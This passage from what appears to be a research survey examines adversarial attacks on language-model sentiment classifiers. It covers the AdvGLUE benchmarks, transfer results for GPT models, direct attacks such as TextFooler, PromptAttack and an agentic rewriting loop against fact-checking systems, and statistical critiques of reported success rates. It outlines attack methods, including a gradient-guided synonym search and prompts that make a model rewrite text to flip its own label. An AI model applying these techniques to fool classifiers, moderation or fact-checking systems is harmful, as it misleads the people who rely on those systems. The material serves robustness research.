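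Liu and colleagues list a price of $2.50 per million input tokens for GPT-4o. If each call uses 60 input tokens for MR and 300 for IMDB, the attack would cost about $25 on MR and $850 on IMDB, not counting the output. Estimating each probability from 20 separate calls would raise these figures to about $500 and $17,000. Attacking a model with public weights and up to 8 billion parameters avoids the charge, because the model can run on a single consumer graphics card.

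The real number of calls could be higher or lower, because the averages come from attacks on BERT. TextFooler tries more words before it succeeds or stops when a model is harder to fool. Long reasoning also adds output tokens to every call, and GPT-4o's output tokens cost four times as much as its input tokens.

*TF-Attack* (2024) uses ChatGPT to sort the words into five levels of influence on the sentiment, so the attack does not have to query the target to rank them. For TextFooler, this would save one query per word, or about 20 of the 166 for an MR sentence and 215 of the 1,134 for an IMDB review. Most queries are used to test replacement words. A fixed query limit per text caps the total. At LBA's limits, 1,000 texts take at most 50,000 calls for MR and 200,000 for Yelp, though a low limit can also reduce the success rate.

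## How do instruction-tuned models handle adversarial reviews made against other models?

The way to test a prompted model with the least compute is to run it on a fixed set of reviews that an attack has already edited. These reviews are called transferred examples because the attack searched for the edits against a different model, known as the surrogate. The test takes one query per review and needs only the predicted label. Every model is tested on the same reviews, and people can check beforehand that the edits left the sentiment unchanged.

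The best-known set of this kind is AdvGLUE. Wang, Xu and colleagues built it for *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) by editing texts from GLUE, a collection of language tests that includes SST-2.

### Building the sentiment part of AdvGLUE

Wang, Xu and colleagues took the 872 labelled sentences in SST-2's development set, which developers use to check a model while they build it, and ran several attacks on them. They also added some sentences written from templates. The finished test set has 1,420 sentiment texts:

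| Type of text | Source | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms from embeddings | TextFooler | 204 |
| Misspellings | TextBugger | 197 |
| Other word changes | SememePSO, BERT-ATTACK, CompAttack | 330 |
| Changed sentence structure | T3, SCPN, AdvFever | 211 |
| Added distractions, such as random web links | Fixed rules | 320 |
| Handwritten templates | CheckList | 158 |

The surrogates were three classifiers fine-tuned on GLUE: BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. An edited text had to pass four checks:

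1. It had to fool all three surrogates, including the two that the attack had not searched against.
2. If the attack changed words, it could change no more than 15% of them. For attacks on sentence structure, the researchers kept the versions most similar to the original.
3. At least four of five crowd workers had to agree on its sentiment. Each worker had first labelled at least 85% of a practice batch correctly.
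4. The label they agreed on had to be the original one.

TextFooler fooled the surrogates on 95.4% of the SST-2 sentences they had classified correctly, but on only 9.0% after these checks. For TextBugger, the rate fell from 88.1% to 8.9%. The paper's abstract attributes losses of around 90% to edits that changed the meaning or misled the annotators. Its breakdown supports a weaker criticism of the attacks, because the automatic checks removed 60–80% of the examples before anyone read them.

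The researchers skipped the checks for the 478 distraction and template texts because they considered these valid by construction. Nearly half of the sentiment texts (689 of 1,420) don't come from word-level attacks, so a model's overall score is a poor measure of how well it handles synonyms and misspellings.

Of the 1,420 texts, 830 are labeled positive, so a program that always answered "positive" would score 58.5%. Large fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa and DeBERTa classified about 96% of unedited SST-2 sentences correctly but scored 58.5% and 57.9% on AdvGLUE. BERT scored 33.0%, and ALBERT did best of the standard models at 66.8%. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that a human annotator picked at random for each filtered SST-2 text agreed with the majority 87% of the time.

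The test texts are hidden, so developers have to submit a model to get a score. The researchers published a smaller, labeled development set that includes 148 sentiment texts.

### ChatGPT in February 2023

In *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) gave those 148 texts to the 13 February 2023 version of ChatGPT and asked for a one-word answer, "positive" or "negative". They report an attack success rate of 39.9% on sentiment, the lowest of the ten models they compared.

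The paper defines the success rate as a share of the texts a model classified correctly before the attack, but ChatGPT's figure looks like a plain error rate. It equals 59 wrong answers out of 148, and the same table gives random guessing a "success rate" of 50%. ChatGPT's accuracy on the edited texts was therefore about 60%. Without its accuracy on the unedited texts, we can't tell how many of the 59 errors the edits caused.

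A set of 148 texts also leaves a wide margin of error. With p for the error rate, n for the number of texts and z = 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

ChatGPT misclassified 59 of the 148 sentences, which gives an interval from 32% to 48% for its error rate. Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model from Google, misclassified 60 (40.5%), one more than ChatGPT. GPT-J and BLOOM both had error rates of 48.7%, almost exactly what a program would get by answering "positive" every time, and they may have done that.

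The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula assumes that the texts are independent. The public set draws on only about 87 of the 872 original sentences, so many of its texts must be different edits of the same sentence, and a model that misclassifies one version will often misclassify the others.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March 2023

In *DecodingTrust*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the hidden AdvGLUE texts and their unedited originals. They also made a new set, AdvGLUE++, by attacking three language models with public weights (Alpaca 7B, Vicuna 13B and StableVicuna 13B). The attacks were TextFooler, TextBugger, BERT-ATTACK, SememePSO and SemAttack, which combines misspellings with several kinds of word replacement. This time the surrogate models were prompted to classify the text, so the attacks used the probabilities of the candidate labels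 given the prompt.

The table gives accuracy on sentiment separately from the average over all the tasks. In most of the tasks, the model judges whether one text follows from another, answers it or means the same thing. The figures for unedited text and AdvGLUE come from the simplest of the three prompts that Wang, Chen and colleagues tried.

| Model and task | Unedited | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ (Alpaca) | AdvGLUE++ (Vicuna) | AdvGLUE++ (StableVicuna) |
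|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, sentiment | 87.4% | 69.9% | 77.2% | 84.6% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4, all tasks | 87.6% | 78.2% | 55.6% | 59.0% | 63.3% |
| GPT-3.5, sentiment | 84.2% | 62.6% | 64.9% | 72.9% | 70.6% |
| GPT-3.5, all tasks | 79.1% | 67.4% | 49.2% | 50.4% | 59.7% |

On AdvGLUE, GPT-4 lost 17.5 points on sentiment, about twice its average loss. In one example, changing "experienced" to "skilled" flipped its label. Wang, Chen and colleagues present AdvGLUE++ as the stronger attack, and the averages support this, but both models classified its sentiment texts more accurately than AdvGLUE's.

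This may be because AdvGLUE++ contains only word-level edits, while AdvGLUE also has altered sentence structures and distractions. Averaged over the tasks, GPT-4 got 19.8% of AdvGLUE's word-level texts and 31.6% of its sentence-level texts wrong. AdvGLUE's filtered texts had already fooled three classifiers, which may also make them harder for any model.

*DecodingTrust* concludes from averages across tasks that GPT-3.5 is on a par with the best model on the AdvGLUE leaderboard. On sentiment alone, that model scored 59.1%, below GPT-3.5's 62.6%, but the older model ALBERT beat GPT-3.5 with 66.8%, three points behind GPT-4.

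TextFooler and TextBugger produced quite different results depending on the surrogate. These are the error rates on the AdvGLUE++ sentiment texts:

| Attack and surrogate | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, Alpaca | 23.0% | 15.9% |
| TextFooler, Vicuna | 19.3% | 13.4% |
| TextFooler, StableVicuna | 54.8% | 38.2% |
| TextBugger, Alpaca | 15.1% | 9.4% |
| TextBugger, Vicuna | 15.1% | 9.1% |
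| TextBugger, StableVicuna | 57.8% | 43.9% |

Wang, Chen and colleagues call these figures attack success rates, but they calculate them as 1 minus accuracy, which also counts sentences the model would have misclassified without the edits. GPT-4 misclassified 12.6% of the unedited sentences that correspond to AdvGLUE. Its 9% error rate on sentences that TextBugger edited to fool Alpaca and Vicuna therefore does not show that the edits reduced its accuracy, though the two sets of sentences are different.

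With StableVicuna as the surrogate, the error rate for the same attack was more than four times as high. StableVicuna is a version of Vicuna with further training on human preferences, and it isn't obvious why reviews altered to fool it transfer so much better. They may contain heavier edits. A statement such as "GPT-4 resists TextBugger" therefore means little without the name of the surrogate.

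Few of the errors came from answers outside the two labels. On average across all the AdvGLUE tasks, 0.24% of GPT-4's answers and 2.12% of GPT-3.5's were not among the options in the prompt. In these cases, GPT-4 tended to label the sentence neutral, while GPT-3.5 often described it as jumbled or unclear.

### Scores published since 2025

AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ are still in use, but papers that use them often report only an average over tasks, or test models that were already old. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (July 2025) gives separate figures for SST-2. With its basic prompt, Llama 3 8B classified 61.8% of the original sentences correctly and 42.0% of the AdvGLUE versions. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 86.3%.

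Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, is the newest model with a sentiment score in these studies of AdvGLUE texts. Its result is hard to interpret because it classifies only 62% of ordinary film sentences correctly, so it works poorly as a classifier even without an attack.

The percentages for both models are consistent with a test set of 131 texts, probably the 148 public texts minus about 17 handwritten templates, which have no original to compare with. At that size, the 95% Wilson interval for GPT-3.5's 86.3% is 79% to 91%.

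In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025) describe a platform they used to test more than 50 models, including GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0. They report that GPT-4o is susceptible to adversarial attacks, but their example is a weakness on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. The platform's AdvGLUE test has 576 prompts, the same number as the AdvGLUE texts that Wang, Hu and colleagues used across their five classification tasks. Its sentiment score therefore probably rests on the same 148 public texts, with the same wide margins of error.

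The documentation for aiXamine's sentiment test misinterprets AdvGLUE by presenting the score as a guide to whether adversaries could break a model's safeguards. A model that labels an edited negative film review as positive has made a classification error, which is not evidence of whether it would help someone do harm.

*FLUKE* (2025) includes a later model, GPT-5, in a gentler test that applies ordinary linguistic changes to sentiment texts. It reports an "unrobustness" percentage, where 0% is best. For spelling changes, GPT-5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 scored 0%, and BERT scored 4%. The reported intervals are consistent with tests of 100 texts, and the interval given for 0% is "0.0 to 0.0". However, the Wilson formula gives an upper limit of 3.7% for no failures in 100, and BERT's interval starts at 1.6%, so the test barely separates GPT-5 from BERT. The edits are also mild, since BERT scored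 only 4% here, while TextBugger succeeded against a fine-tuned BERT 68% of the time in the SST-2 experiment with Charmer.

### What transferred examples leave out

If a transferred example flips a model's label, a damaging edit exists for that review. If it doesn't, little follows, because the attack never consulted the model and a different synonym might have worked. For any set of correctly classified reviews and any limits on the edits:

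share flipped by transferred examples ≤ share that some allowed edit could flip

Transferred examples can expose a model's weakness, but a model that withstands them is not necessarily robust, because direct attacks can do far more damage, as Charmer did against Llama 2.

*Decomposed Trust* (2025), which uses AdvGLUE++ to test compressed language models, measures how much accuracy drops between the original texts and their edited versions. If the two accuracies cover matching texts, the drop is the minimum share of texts on which the edits turned a right answer into a wrong one. The actual share is higher if some edits also turned wrong answers into right ones.

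GPT-4's accuracy on AdvGLUE fell by 17.5 points, from 87.4% to 69.9%, so the edits flipped at least 20% (17.5 / 87.4) of the sentences it had classified correctly. They flipped at most 34% (30.1 / 87.4), because GPT-4 got 30.1% of the texts wrong after editing. These limits are approximate because the templates have no originals.

Neither figure applies to reviews in general, because AdvGLUE kept only the edits that passed its checks. TextFooler produced such an edit for about 9% of the SST-2 sentences that the surrogates had classified correctly. If a quarter of those edits also fooled GPT-4, the attack would have been shown to work on only about 2% of ordinary sentences. GPT-4's real vulnerability could be far higher, but the transferred texts would not show it.

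### The advantage of not being the surrogate

Choosing texts because they fooled one model makes every other model look better by comparison. Suppose two equally robust models, A and B, each misclassify 20 of the same 100 edited reviews, and 8 of those reviews fool both. If an experimenter keeps only the 20 that fooled A, A scores 0% and B scores 60%. Keeping the 20 that fooled B would reverse the scores.

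AdvGLUE's filter kept only texts that fooled the surrogates, so the surrogates score 0% on the filtered texts. The BERT and RoBERTa models in the published results are new copies, trained from different random starting points, but they probably share many of the surrogates' weaknesses. This may largely explain why BERT scored 33% on sentiment, when always answering "positive" would score 58.5%. The gap between BERT and GPT-4 therefore exaggerates the progress in robustness. The filter also removed any texts that would fool GPT-4 but not BERT.

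Comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 is fairer, since neither was a surrogate, but AdvGLUE++ may still favor GPT-4. Alpaca learned to follow instructions from examples generated by GPT-3.5, so it may have picked up some of that model's weaknesses. GPT-4's lead on sentiment was 12 points on the AdvGLUE++ texts made against Alpaca and 7 points on AdvGLUE, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

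The selection matters less when an experimenter compares two versions of the same model, such as before and after an update, as long as neither was a surrogate.

### Test texts in the training data

A language model's training data may include the test examples. Wang, Hu and colleagues chose not to use GLUE-X, a benchmark built on GLUE, because ChatGPT's training data might include all of GLUE. They did use AdvGLUE, which raises the same concern because it is also built on GLUE. Its word-level attacks could change at most 15% of the words, so a model that has memorised the original sentence and its label may still match the edited sentence to them.

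Hiding AdvGLUE's test set doesn't remove this problem, because the original texts are public. The 148 development texts have been online with their labels since 2021, so they are even more exposed.

The scores on those texts are at least suspicious. ChatGPT, from the GPT-3.5 series, classified about 60% of them correctly in February 2023, while the 2025 paper reports 86.3% for GPT-3.5. Leaving out the templates can't explain the difference. Even if all 17 or so templates were among ChatGPT's 59 errors, it would still have misclassified 42 of the other 131 texts, an accuracy of 68%. GPT-3.5 also scored 100% on the originals in the 2025 paper, compared with 84.2% on a different set of originals in *DecodingTrust*.

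Memorising the test texts would produce this pattern, but so could a later version of the model or a better prompt. The earlier results are evidence against memorisation, because a model that had memorised SST-2's labels and used them should have scored higher than 84% or 87% on unedited sentences.

To check directly whether a model was trained on the original reviews, researchers could run the same attacks, with the same surrogates and filters, on reviews written after the model's training data ends. If its accuracy falls much further on the new reviews than on the old ones, the old ones were probably in its training data.

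## What success rates do attacks reach when they search against the language model itself?

Direct attacks on prompted sentiment classifiers have succeeded at rates from below 10% to above 95%. Unlike a transferred example, a direct attack can try another edit on the same model when the first one fails. Its success rate still depends on how well it searches and which edits it is allowed to make.

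### Size, architecture and instruction tuning

Yang and colleagues made the widest comparison, attacking 13 models from the T5, OPT and Llama families. They first fine-tuned every model on the dataset, so their success rates do not apply to models that are only prompted, although each input still began with a short question about the sentiment.

Their white-box attack replaces words with synonyms and builds on the geometry-inspired attack by Meng and Wattenhofer:

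1. Compute the gradient of the loss for each word's embedding, averaging over the word's tokens, and pick an influential word.
2. List possible replacements and discard those whose cosine similarity to the original word is below a threshold.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the text and measure how far the text's representation moves along the gradient.
4. Keep the candidate that moves it furthest, then repeat for a set number of rounds.

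The printed formula in step 4 uses the size of the movement but not its sign, so the attack could choose a word that makes the classifier more confident in the correct label. If the code does the same, the attack is weaker than it could be.

The table gives clean accuracy and attack success rate for seven of the models.

| Fine-tuned model | IMDB accuracy | IMDB success | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 success |
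|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 220M | 80.1% | 94.6% | 88.8% | 86.2% |
| T5 3B | 91.5% | 64.4% | 95.0% | 84.4% |
| OPT 125M | 86.2% | 23.0% | 88.1% | 15.9% |
| OPT 2.7B | 92.0% | 16.8% | 89.0% | 11.0% |
| OPT 13B | 94.3% | 15.0% | 96.6% | 18.5% |
| Llama 7B | 94.8% | 13.5% | 96.8% | 15.3% |
| Llama 13B | 94.7% | 13.0% | 96.3% | 15.7% |

Larger models were generally harder to fool on IMDB, but not on SST-2. The success rate of attacks on OPT on SST-2 fell to 10.4% at 6.7 billion parameters and then rose to 18.5% at 13 billion. T5 was most vulnerable on SST-2 at a middle size, 770 million parameters, where 94.0% of attacks succeeded.

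The attack success rate on IMDB for the largest T5 model, with 11 billion parameters, is 66.0% in one table and 47.5% in another. The 66.0% is probably a copying error, because its row matches the figures for a different model, Flan-T5 11B, in every column. If 47.5% is correct, T5 kept getting harder to fool up to its largest size; otherwise, the improvement stopped at 3 billion parameters.

Yang and colleagues conclude that decoder-only models such as OPT and Llama, which process text from left to right, are more robust than T5, which has a separate encoder to read the input. The gap is large at every model size, but the attack changed far more words when it targeted T5. On IMDB, it replaced 14.1% of the words for T5 3B and 4.0% for OPT 2.7B. Yang and colleagues do not state how many rounds the attack ran, so its lower success rate against OPT may partly reflect a search that made fewer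 edits.

The gradient may also have predicted the best edit poorly, as it can for HotFlip. Charmer, which needs no gradients, succeeded far more often against Llama 2 than this attack did against Llama, though Charmer used misspellings and attacked a prompted model.

To study instruction tuning, Yang and colleagues compared T5 with Flan-T5 on IMDB. Flan-T5 was easier to fool at four of the five sizes. At 3 billion parameters, for example, the attack succeeded 74.9% of the time against Flan-T5 and 64.4% against T5. The exception was at 220 million parameters, where the rates were 88.6% for Flan-T5 and 94.6% for T5. Yang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that Flan-T5's instruction data included datasets similar to IMDB, which would make its most influential words easier for an attacker to find. Both models were also fine-tuned on IMDB, which may have hidden part of the effect of instruction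 tuning.

Yang and colleagues tested OPT both with a classification head, which outputs one score per class, and with label words from the model's full vocabulary. For the smallest model, the attack succeeded 31.5% of the time with the head and 23.0% with label words. For models with 1.3 billion parameters or more, the two rates differed by less than 1.5 points. Using label words alone therefore seems to make little difference in larger models. The gaps of 12 to 23 points that Liang and colleagues found between prompted and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 probably come mainly from the training.

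Yang and colleagues also found that neither lower numerical precision nor LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning, had much effect on the success rate.

Yang and colleagues do not give the number of texts they attacked, so the smaller differences are hard to judge. Some of the edits are also poor. One changed "Waitress messed up 2 orders" to "Waitress eventhough up 2 orders", which removes the complaint instead of rephrasing it. They list this restaurant review under IMDB, a collection of film reviews.

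### When a language model writes the edits

TextFooler and its relatives take replacement words from a fixed source. Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Can Fool Itself*, instead asked the target model to write the adversarial text. Their attack, PromptAttack, sends the model a request with three parts:

- the original review and its correct label
- the aim, which is a new version with the same meaning that should receive a different label
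- one of nine instructions for the edit, such as replacing at most two words with synonyms, changing at most two letters, or paraphrasing the sentence

The attack then asks the same model to classify the new version as it would an ordinary review. The strongest form of PromptAttack generates one version for each of the nine instructions and counts a success if any of them changes the label. This takes nine edit requests and up to nine classifications per review, far fewer queries than TextFooler typically uses.

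A filter rejects small edits that change more than 15% of the words. It also rejects any SST-2 version with a BERTScore below 0.933. BERTScore measures the similarity of two texts by matching the embeddings of their words. If a version fails the filter, the attack submits the original review instead, so the attempt cannot count as a success.

Xu and colleagues tested zero-shot and few-shot prompts, and the table shows the average success rates on SST-2. In the second column of results, the request for an edit included five examples of that kind of edit.

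| Prompted model | Instructions only | With five examples | Instructions only, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.77% | 48.39% | 99.37% |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.44% | 75.37% | 99.30% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.00% | 75.23% | 89.20% |

Xu and colleagues consider the unfiltered rates meaningless, because the edits may have changed what the review says. Most filtered rates are still well above those for transferred examples. AdvGLUE's sentiment texts, for instance, misled GPT-3.5 33.04% of the time in the same experiment. The exception is Llama 2 7B with five examples, where PromptAttack's 48.39% is almost the same as AdvGLUE's 47.84%.

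Each model both writes the edits and classifies the results, so these rates depend on both abilities. Llama 2 7B did worse as an attacker when it was given examples. It often copied their format and wrote two sentences joined by an arrow, which the filter rejected. Its rate of 48.39% therefore partly reflects weak edits. When Xu and colleagues tested the two Llama 2 models on the texts written by GPT-3.5, the attacks succeeded 87% to 90% of the time, more often than against GPT-3.5 itself.

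The overall rates also show little about synonyms and misspellings. The next table breaks down the results for GPT-3.5 on SST-2 by type of edit, without examples.

| Instruction | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Replace up to two words with synonyms | 1.38% |
| Add up to two characters at the end | 3.87% |
| Put typos in up to two words | 4.31% |
| Delete up to two unimportant words | 4.88% |
| Paraphrase the sentence | 10.41% |
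| Change the sentence structure | 17.55% |
| Change up to two letters | 17.76% |
| Add up to two neutral words | 21.69% |
| Add a meaningless handle, such as @fasuv3 | 22.36% |

The success rates of the synonym instruction and the two misspelling instructions add up to 23.45%, so even if they never succeeded on the same review, they could account for less than half of the combined rate of 56%. The rest comes from additions, deletions and rewrites. In one example, changing "this just felt like it did" to "this just simply felt like it did" turned GPT-3.5's answer from negative to positive.

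The 1.38% success rate for synonyms does not show that GPT-3.5 resists synonym attacks, because the model had only one attempt at each review and no scores showing which words mattered. TextFooler, by contrast, tests dozens of replacements.

Sultana and colleagues later ran PromptAttack against GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. They used the version with examples and switched off both parts of the filter, yet the attack succeeded no more than 1.15% of the time on any of five datasets. They take this as a sign that newer models are not easily misled by small changes.

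The tasks may explain some of the drop, because Sultana and colleagues tested spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news, but not sentiment. The sentiment of a short sentence from a film review can depend on a single adjective, whereas a spam message with one changed word still has its telephone number and prize offer. Running PromptAttack on SST-2 with the same two models would help separate the effect of newer models from that of different tasks.

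### Rewriting with feedback

Sultana and colleagues' more elaborate attack, Dynamic Deceptor, succeeded against these models. One copy of the language model explains why the text received its label, a second turns the explanation into instructions, and a third rewrites the text. A fourth scores the rewrite for similarity on a scale from 1 to 10. The minimum score was 6 with Llama as the scorer and 7 with GPT-4o. If the rewrite fails, the attack revises the instructions and tries again, for up to eight rounds.

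Sultana and colleagues sampled 100 texts from four of the datasets and 300 from the fifth, and attacked those the model classified correctly. Dynamic Deceptor succeeded 47% to 97% of the time against GPT-4o and 61% to 100% against Llama 3 70B, depending on the dataset. On unedited texts, GPT-4o's accuracy was at least 87% on every dataset. Llama's was at least 89%, except on fake news, where it was 69%.

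Many of these successes are probably not adversarial examples in the strict sense, because the rewriting can change the correct label. In one example, the model followed an instruction to remove all offensive language from a tweet by replacing an insult with "this person", and the new label counted as a success. In a fake-news example, a false claim that a congressman was "responsible for" a loan guarantee became a claim that he "supported" it, which may be true. Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that some rewrites neutralise the original. A similar attack on a sentiment classifier could succeed by toning down a complaint until it was no longer negative.

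The similarity scores did not reliably keep rewrites close to the originals. When Llama rewrote hate speech, it gave its own rewrites an average similarity score of 7.7 out of 10, but their average cosine similarity to the originals, measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder, was only 0.10. TextBugger requires at least 0.8.

Sultana and colleagues reply that the encoder is unreliable. It gave a similarity of 0.82 to a sentence calling a project a complete success and one calling it a complete failure, while GPT-4o gave the pair 1 out of 10. The encoder's score would pass TextBugger's threshold, so this unreliability is a serious problem for older attacks too.

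Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, used a similar feedback loop against fact-checking systems, which look up evidence before they judge a claim. With ten queries per claim, GPT-4o rewrote the claim and a second agent revised GPT-4o's instructions after every failure. On 500 political claims, the attack succeeded 20% to 40% of the time against three modern systems that use language models.

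This experiment is a rare source of figures for TextFooler and TextBugger against recent language models, although the task is not sentiment.

| System | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | TextBugger | GPT-4o with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 71.2% | 3.09% | 2.80% | 30.35% |
| Verifact | 82.4% | 2.18% | 1.94% | 40.34% |
| Perplexity | 86.2% | 1.16% | 0.00% | 19.95% |

The TextFooler rates correspond to 11, 9 and 5 of the claims that each system had classified correctly. TextFooler and TextBugger searched for edits against RoBERTa, a smaller fine-tuned classifier, without querying these systems, because both attacks need probabilities that the systems do not return. Their rates therefore measure how often examples found against RoBERTa also fool the systems.

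The low query limit was another handicap. The claims averaged 103 characters, or perhaps 17 words, and TextFooler uses one query per word just to rank the words. If the ten-query limit applied to its search on RoBERTa, TextFooler would often have run out of queries before trying any synonyms.

Bethany and colleagues argue that most of GPT-4o's advantage comes from rewriting whole sentences, since it still succeeded 15% to 36% of the time without the second agent. But that version could still query the real systems, so the comparison does not separate the effect of rewriting from that of direct access. A fairer test would also develop GPT-4o's rewrites against RoBERTa and then try them on the real systems.

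### Two reported success rates of zero

*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) reports a 0% success rate for TextFooler against Flan-T5, compared with 93.75% against BERT. BERTAttack, which takes its replacement words from BERT, also had a 0% success rate against RoBERTa. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that Flan-T5 and RoBERTa are remarkably resilient.

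The first problem is that the RoBERTa test had only seven texts to attack, because the classifier already got 13 of the 20 wrong. With no successes in n attempts, the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval is z² / (n + z²). For seven attempts, this is 3.84 / 10.84, or 35%. A second table in the paper gives RoBERTa's clean accuracy as 20% instead of 35%. If that is correct and the test used 20 texts, there were only four attempts, and the upper limit is 49%.

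Gidatkar and colleagues do not state how many texts they attacked in the Flan-T5 test, but the other figures again suggest seven. Flan-T5's clean accuracy was 35%, or 7 out of 20, and dividing 1,173 queries among seven attacks gives the average of 167.57 queries per attack.

The clean accuracies are a bigger problem. Random guessing between two labels would be right about half the time, but Flan-T5 got 35%, and BERT got 48% in the test with TextFooler. The BERT that Jin and colleagues attacked classified 86% of MR sentences correctly. Even on the public AdvGLUE sentences, Flan-T5 got about 60% right in the earlier test by Wang, Hu and colleagues.

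These classifiers may not have been working. If a fault in the harness made Flan-T5 return the same label for every text, its clean accuracy would equal the share of texts with that label. No edit could then change its answer, so every attack would fail and the classifier would look perfectly robust. In a smaller test of BERT with BERTAttack, BERT's clean accuracy was also 35%, and the texts had the same average length as in the Flan-T5 test, 8.7 words. This would happen if both classifiers were tested on the same 20 texts and gave them all the same label, though the published figures are not enough to confirm it.

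An untrained classifier could explain the opposite result for BERT. Gidatkar and colleagues describe their models as pre-trained and do not mention fine-tuning them on SST-2. Without fine-tuning, BERT's output layer contains random weights and may give both labels a probability near 50%, so almost any edit could change the answer. TextFooler succeeded on 45 of the 48 texts it attacked (Wilson interval 83% to 98%), but the classifier performed no better than chance.

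Gidatkar and colleagues ran the attacks through PromptBench, a toolkit for testing language models, but do not give the prompt template or the rule that turned answers into labels. They tested BERT on SST-2, but assign RoBERTa to SQuAD v2, a question-answering dataset, and Flan-T5 to both datasets. The row with Flan-T5's zero does not name the dataset.

Other experiments also make the zeros hard to believe. Yang and colleagues' white-box attack succeeded 88.6% of the time against a fine-tuned Flan-T5 of about the same size. When Wang, Xu and colleagues built AdvGLUE, TextFooler made their surrogate models, including RoBERTa, misclassify 95.4% of the SST-2 sentences they had originally classified correctly, before any filtering.

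Attacks on RoBERTa used an average of 240 queries each, which measures the attacker's computation. Gidatkar and colleagues also mistake this figure for the computation a strong defence requires, but RoBERTa does the same amount of work on each text whether or not the attack succeeds.

### The sentiment results together

The table lists the main results of direct attacks on sentiment classifiers. It leaves out the figures from Gidatkar and colleagues because their classifiers did no better than chance. "GPT-4o" is in quotation marks because *LBA* identifies that model inconsistently.

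| Study | Edits | Attacker sees | Main limits | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | Misspellings (Charmer-Fast) | Probabilities | 10 character edits | Llama 2 7B, prompted | SST-2 95.47% |
| | | | | Vicuna 7B, prompted | SST-2 91.89% |
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | Misspellings and word swaps (TextBugger) | Probabilities | Similarity of 0.8 | Llama 2 7B, prompted | SST-2 41.89% |
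| | | | | Vicuna 7B, prompted | SST-2 23.01% |
| Formento and colleagues | Synonyms | Stated confidence | 5 words, angular similarity of 0.84 | Llama 3 8B, prompted | SST-2 19.73% |
| | | | | Mistral 7B, prompted | SST-2 17.94% |
| *LBA* | Synonyms | Labels | 50 queries on MR, 200 on Yelp | Llama 2 7B, prompted | MR 89.58%, Yelp 63.11% |
| | | | | Vicuna 7B, prompted | MR 96.61%, Yelp 74.69% |
| | | | | "GPT-4o", prompted | MR 71.68%, Yelp 50.74% |
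| Xu and colleagues | Nine kinds, instructions only | Labels | BERTScore of 0.933 | Llama 2 7B, prompted | SST-2 66.77% |
| | | | | Llama 2 13B, prompted | SST-2 70.44% |
| | | | | GPT-3.5, prompted | SST-2 56.00% |
| Liang and colleagues | Synonyms | Labels | 100 queries | Qwen2.5 1.5B, prompted | MR 44.1%, SST-2 52.6%, Yelp 16.1% |
| | | | | Qwen2.5 1.5B, fine-tuned | MR 32.1%, SST-2 29.6%, Yelp 3.9% |
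| Yang and colleagues | Synonyms | Gradients | Minimum word similarity | Llama 7B, fine-tuned | IMDB 13.50%, SST-2 15.28% |
| | | | | OPT 13B, fine-tuned | IMDB 15.00%, SST-2 18.53% |
| | | | | T5 3B, fine-tuned | IMDB 64.36%, SST-2 84.37% |

Of the four attacks from 2017 to 2019, only TextBugger has a usable result here against a prompted model. Wang, Chen and colleagues ran TextFooler directly against prompted models to create AdvGLUE++, but the error rates they report for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 measure how well the resulting texts transfer to those two models. The nearest substitute is the version of Formento and colleagues' attack that also ranks words by deletion, which reached rates of 28.32% against Llama 3 and 23.04% against Mistral.

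None of these studies reports a result for PWWS or HotFlip against a prompted sentiment classifier. Yang and colleagues' attack uses gradients, as HotFlip does, but it targets fine-tuned models. None of the studies covers a Claude model. Apart from GPT-3.5 and "GPT-4o", every prompted model in the table has 13 billion parameters or fewer.

These success rates can't be used to rank the models, because they depend heavily on the attack. Llama 2 7B alone has rates from 42% to 95% on SST-2. Its 41.89% under TextBugger is lower than GPT-3.5's 56.00% under PromptAttack, but PromptAttack could add words and paraphrase whole sentences, so the difference does not show that Llama 2 7B is more robust.

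These success rates are also an unreliable way to rank the attacks. Charmer-Fast could read probabilities after every edit and had no minimum similarity. Formento and colleagues' attack couldn't read probabilities after every edit, had to meet a minimum similarity, and could change at most five words. The studies also used different prompts, and even two models in the same study can face different sets of reviews, because the attack skips reviews that the target model already misclassifies.

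Comparisons are more reliable when they change one thing at a time, as Liang and colleagues did with prompted and fine-tuned Qwen2.5. Charmer-Fast and TextBugger were tested on the same model, prompt and dataset, so the gap between them reflects differences in the attacks, including their limits.

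## How much do success rates depend on the wording of the prompt?

The wording of a prompt can affect a measured success rate in three ways. A model may label an unedited review differently when the developer rewords the instruction. An edit that flips the label under one prompt template may fail under another. Someone may also edit the instruction or the solved examples instead of the review. Researchers who don't separate these effects may attribute errors to an attack when the wording caused them, or mistake the effect of a new prompt for a defence.

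### Rewording without an attack

In the benchmark *PromptRobust*, formerly called PromptBench, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) began by measuring how well several models did with ordinary prompts. For each dataset, they wrote ten instructions that describe the task and ten that give the model a role, such as a sentiment analysis tool. They used each instruction with and without three solved examples, for a total of 40 prompts. The table gives the average accuracy on SST-2 and the standard deviation, presumably across prompts.

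| Model | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 20B | 95.9% | 1.0 points |
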